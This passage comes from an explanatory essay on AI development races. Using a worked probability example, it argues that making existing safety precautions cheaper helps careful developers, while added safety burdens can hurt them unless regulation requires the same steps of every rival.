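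The experiment varied the danger of the Unsafe choice but not how far the Safe one moved a player forward, so it is only indirect evidence about cheaper safety techniques. A more direct test would move players who choose Safe farther forward, say by 1.3 steps, and measure how many more people choose it. If people copy their opponents, a technique that led one developer to be more careful might also make its rivals more careful.

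### Does safety research hold back careful developers?

Some critics argue that safety research can make a race more dangerous if governments don't require developers to use it. Careful developers adopt each new safeguard and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it and pull ahead. Leading developers may have similar capabilities now, but a small lead could grow as investors favour the leader and its more capable AI speeds up its research. These critics think money for safety research would do more good if spent on lobbying for regulation.

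This argument leaves out the difference between a technique that adds a new burden and one that makes an existing precaution cheaper. In the worked example, the careful developer was already spending money on safety. Halving the cost let it become both safer and faster, so its chance of beating the reckless rival rose from 34% to 38%. If small leads tend to grow, that tendency also helps the careful developer.

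An additional safety test that developers must make room for has the opposite effect on the race. Suppose the cost of safety is still 0.5 and researchers invent a test that uses a tenth of the careful developer's budget. If the developer cuts its speed to make room for the test, its chance of winning falls from 34% to 30%. The test would then have to raise the chance that the developer's system is safe from 61% to 71% to keep the overall chance of a safe outcome at 21%. A less effective test would make a catastrophe more likely, even if it made the developer's own system safer.

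But a careful developer that understood its position would not use such a test. Because the rival's system is never safe, the careful developer's chance of winning with a safe system equals the overall chance of a safe outcome. The critics' argument is therefore strongest when careful developers adopt safeguards without considering the race, perhaps because of earlier promises or pressure from customers. It also depends on reckless developers ignoring the research, but even developers with poor safety grades sometimes use free tools, as xAI did with Petri.

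A line of research can add a burden at first and later remove most of it, as happened with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. A developer that adopted the first version when its rivals hadn't would have been at a real disadvantage, but much of it would have disappeared when the cheaper design came out.

The critics have a stronger case that regulation is necessary. In the worked example, a developer that gains only by winning safely would never choose to spend nothing on safety. The reckless rival must therefore doubt the danger or expect to profit despite it, and cheaper techniques may not persuade it to spend more. A rule could require both developers to run the additional test. Neither would then lose ground to the other, so even a modest improvement in safety would be worthwhile. Cheaper techniques would make such a rule easier to follow and probably easier to pass.
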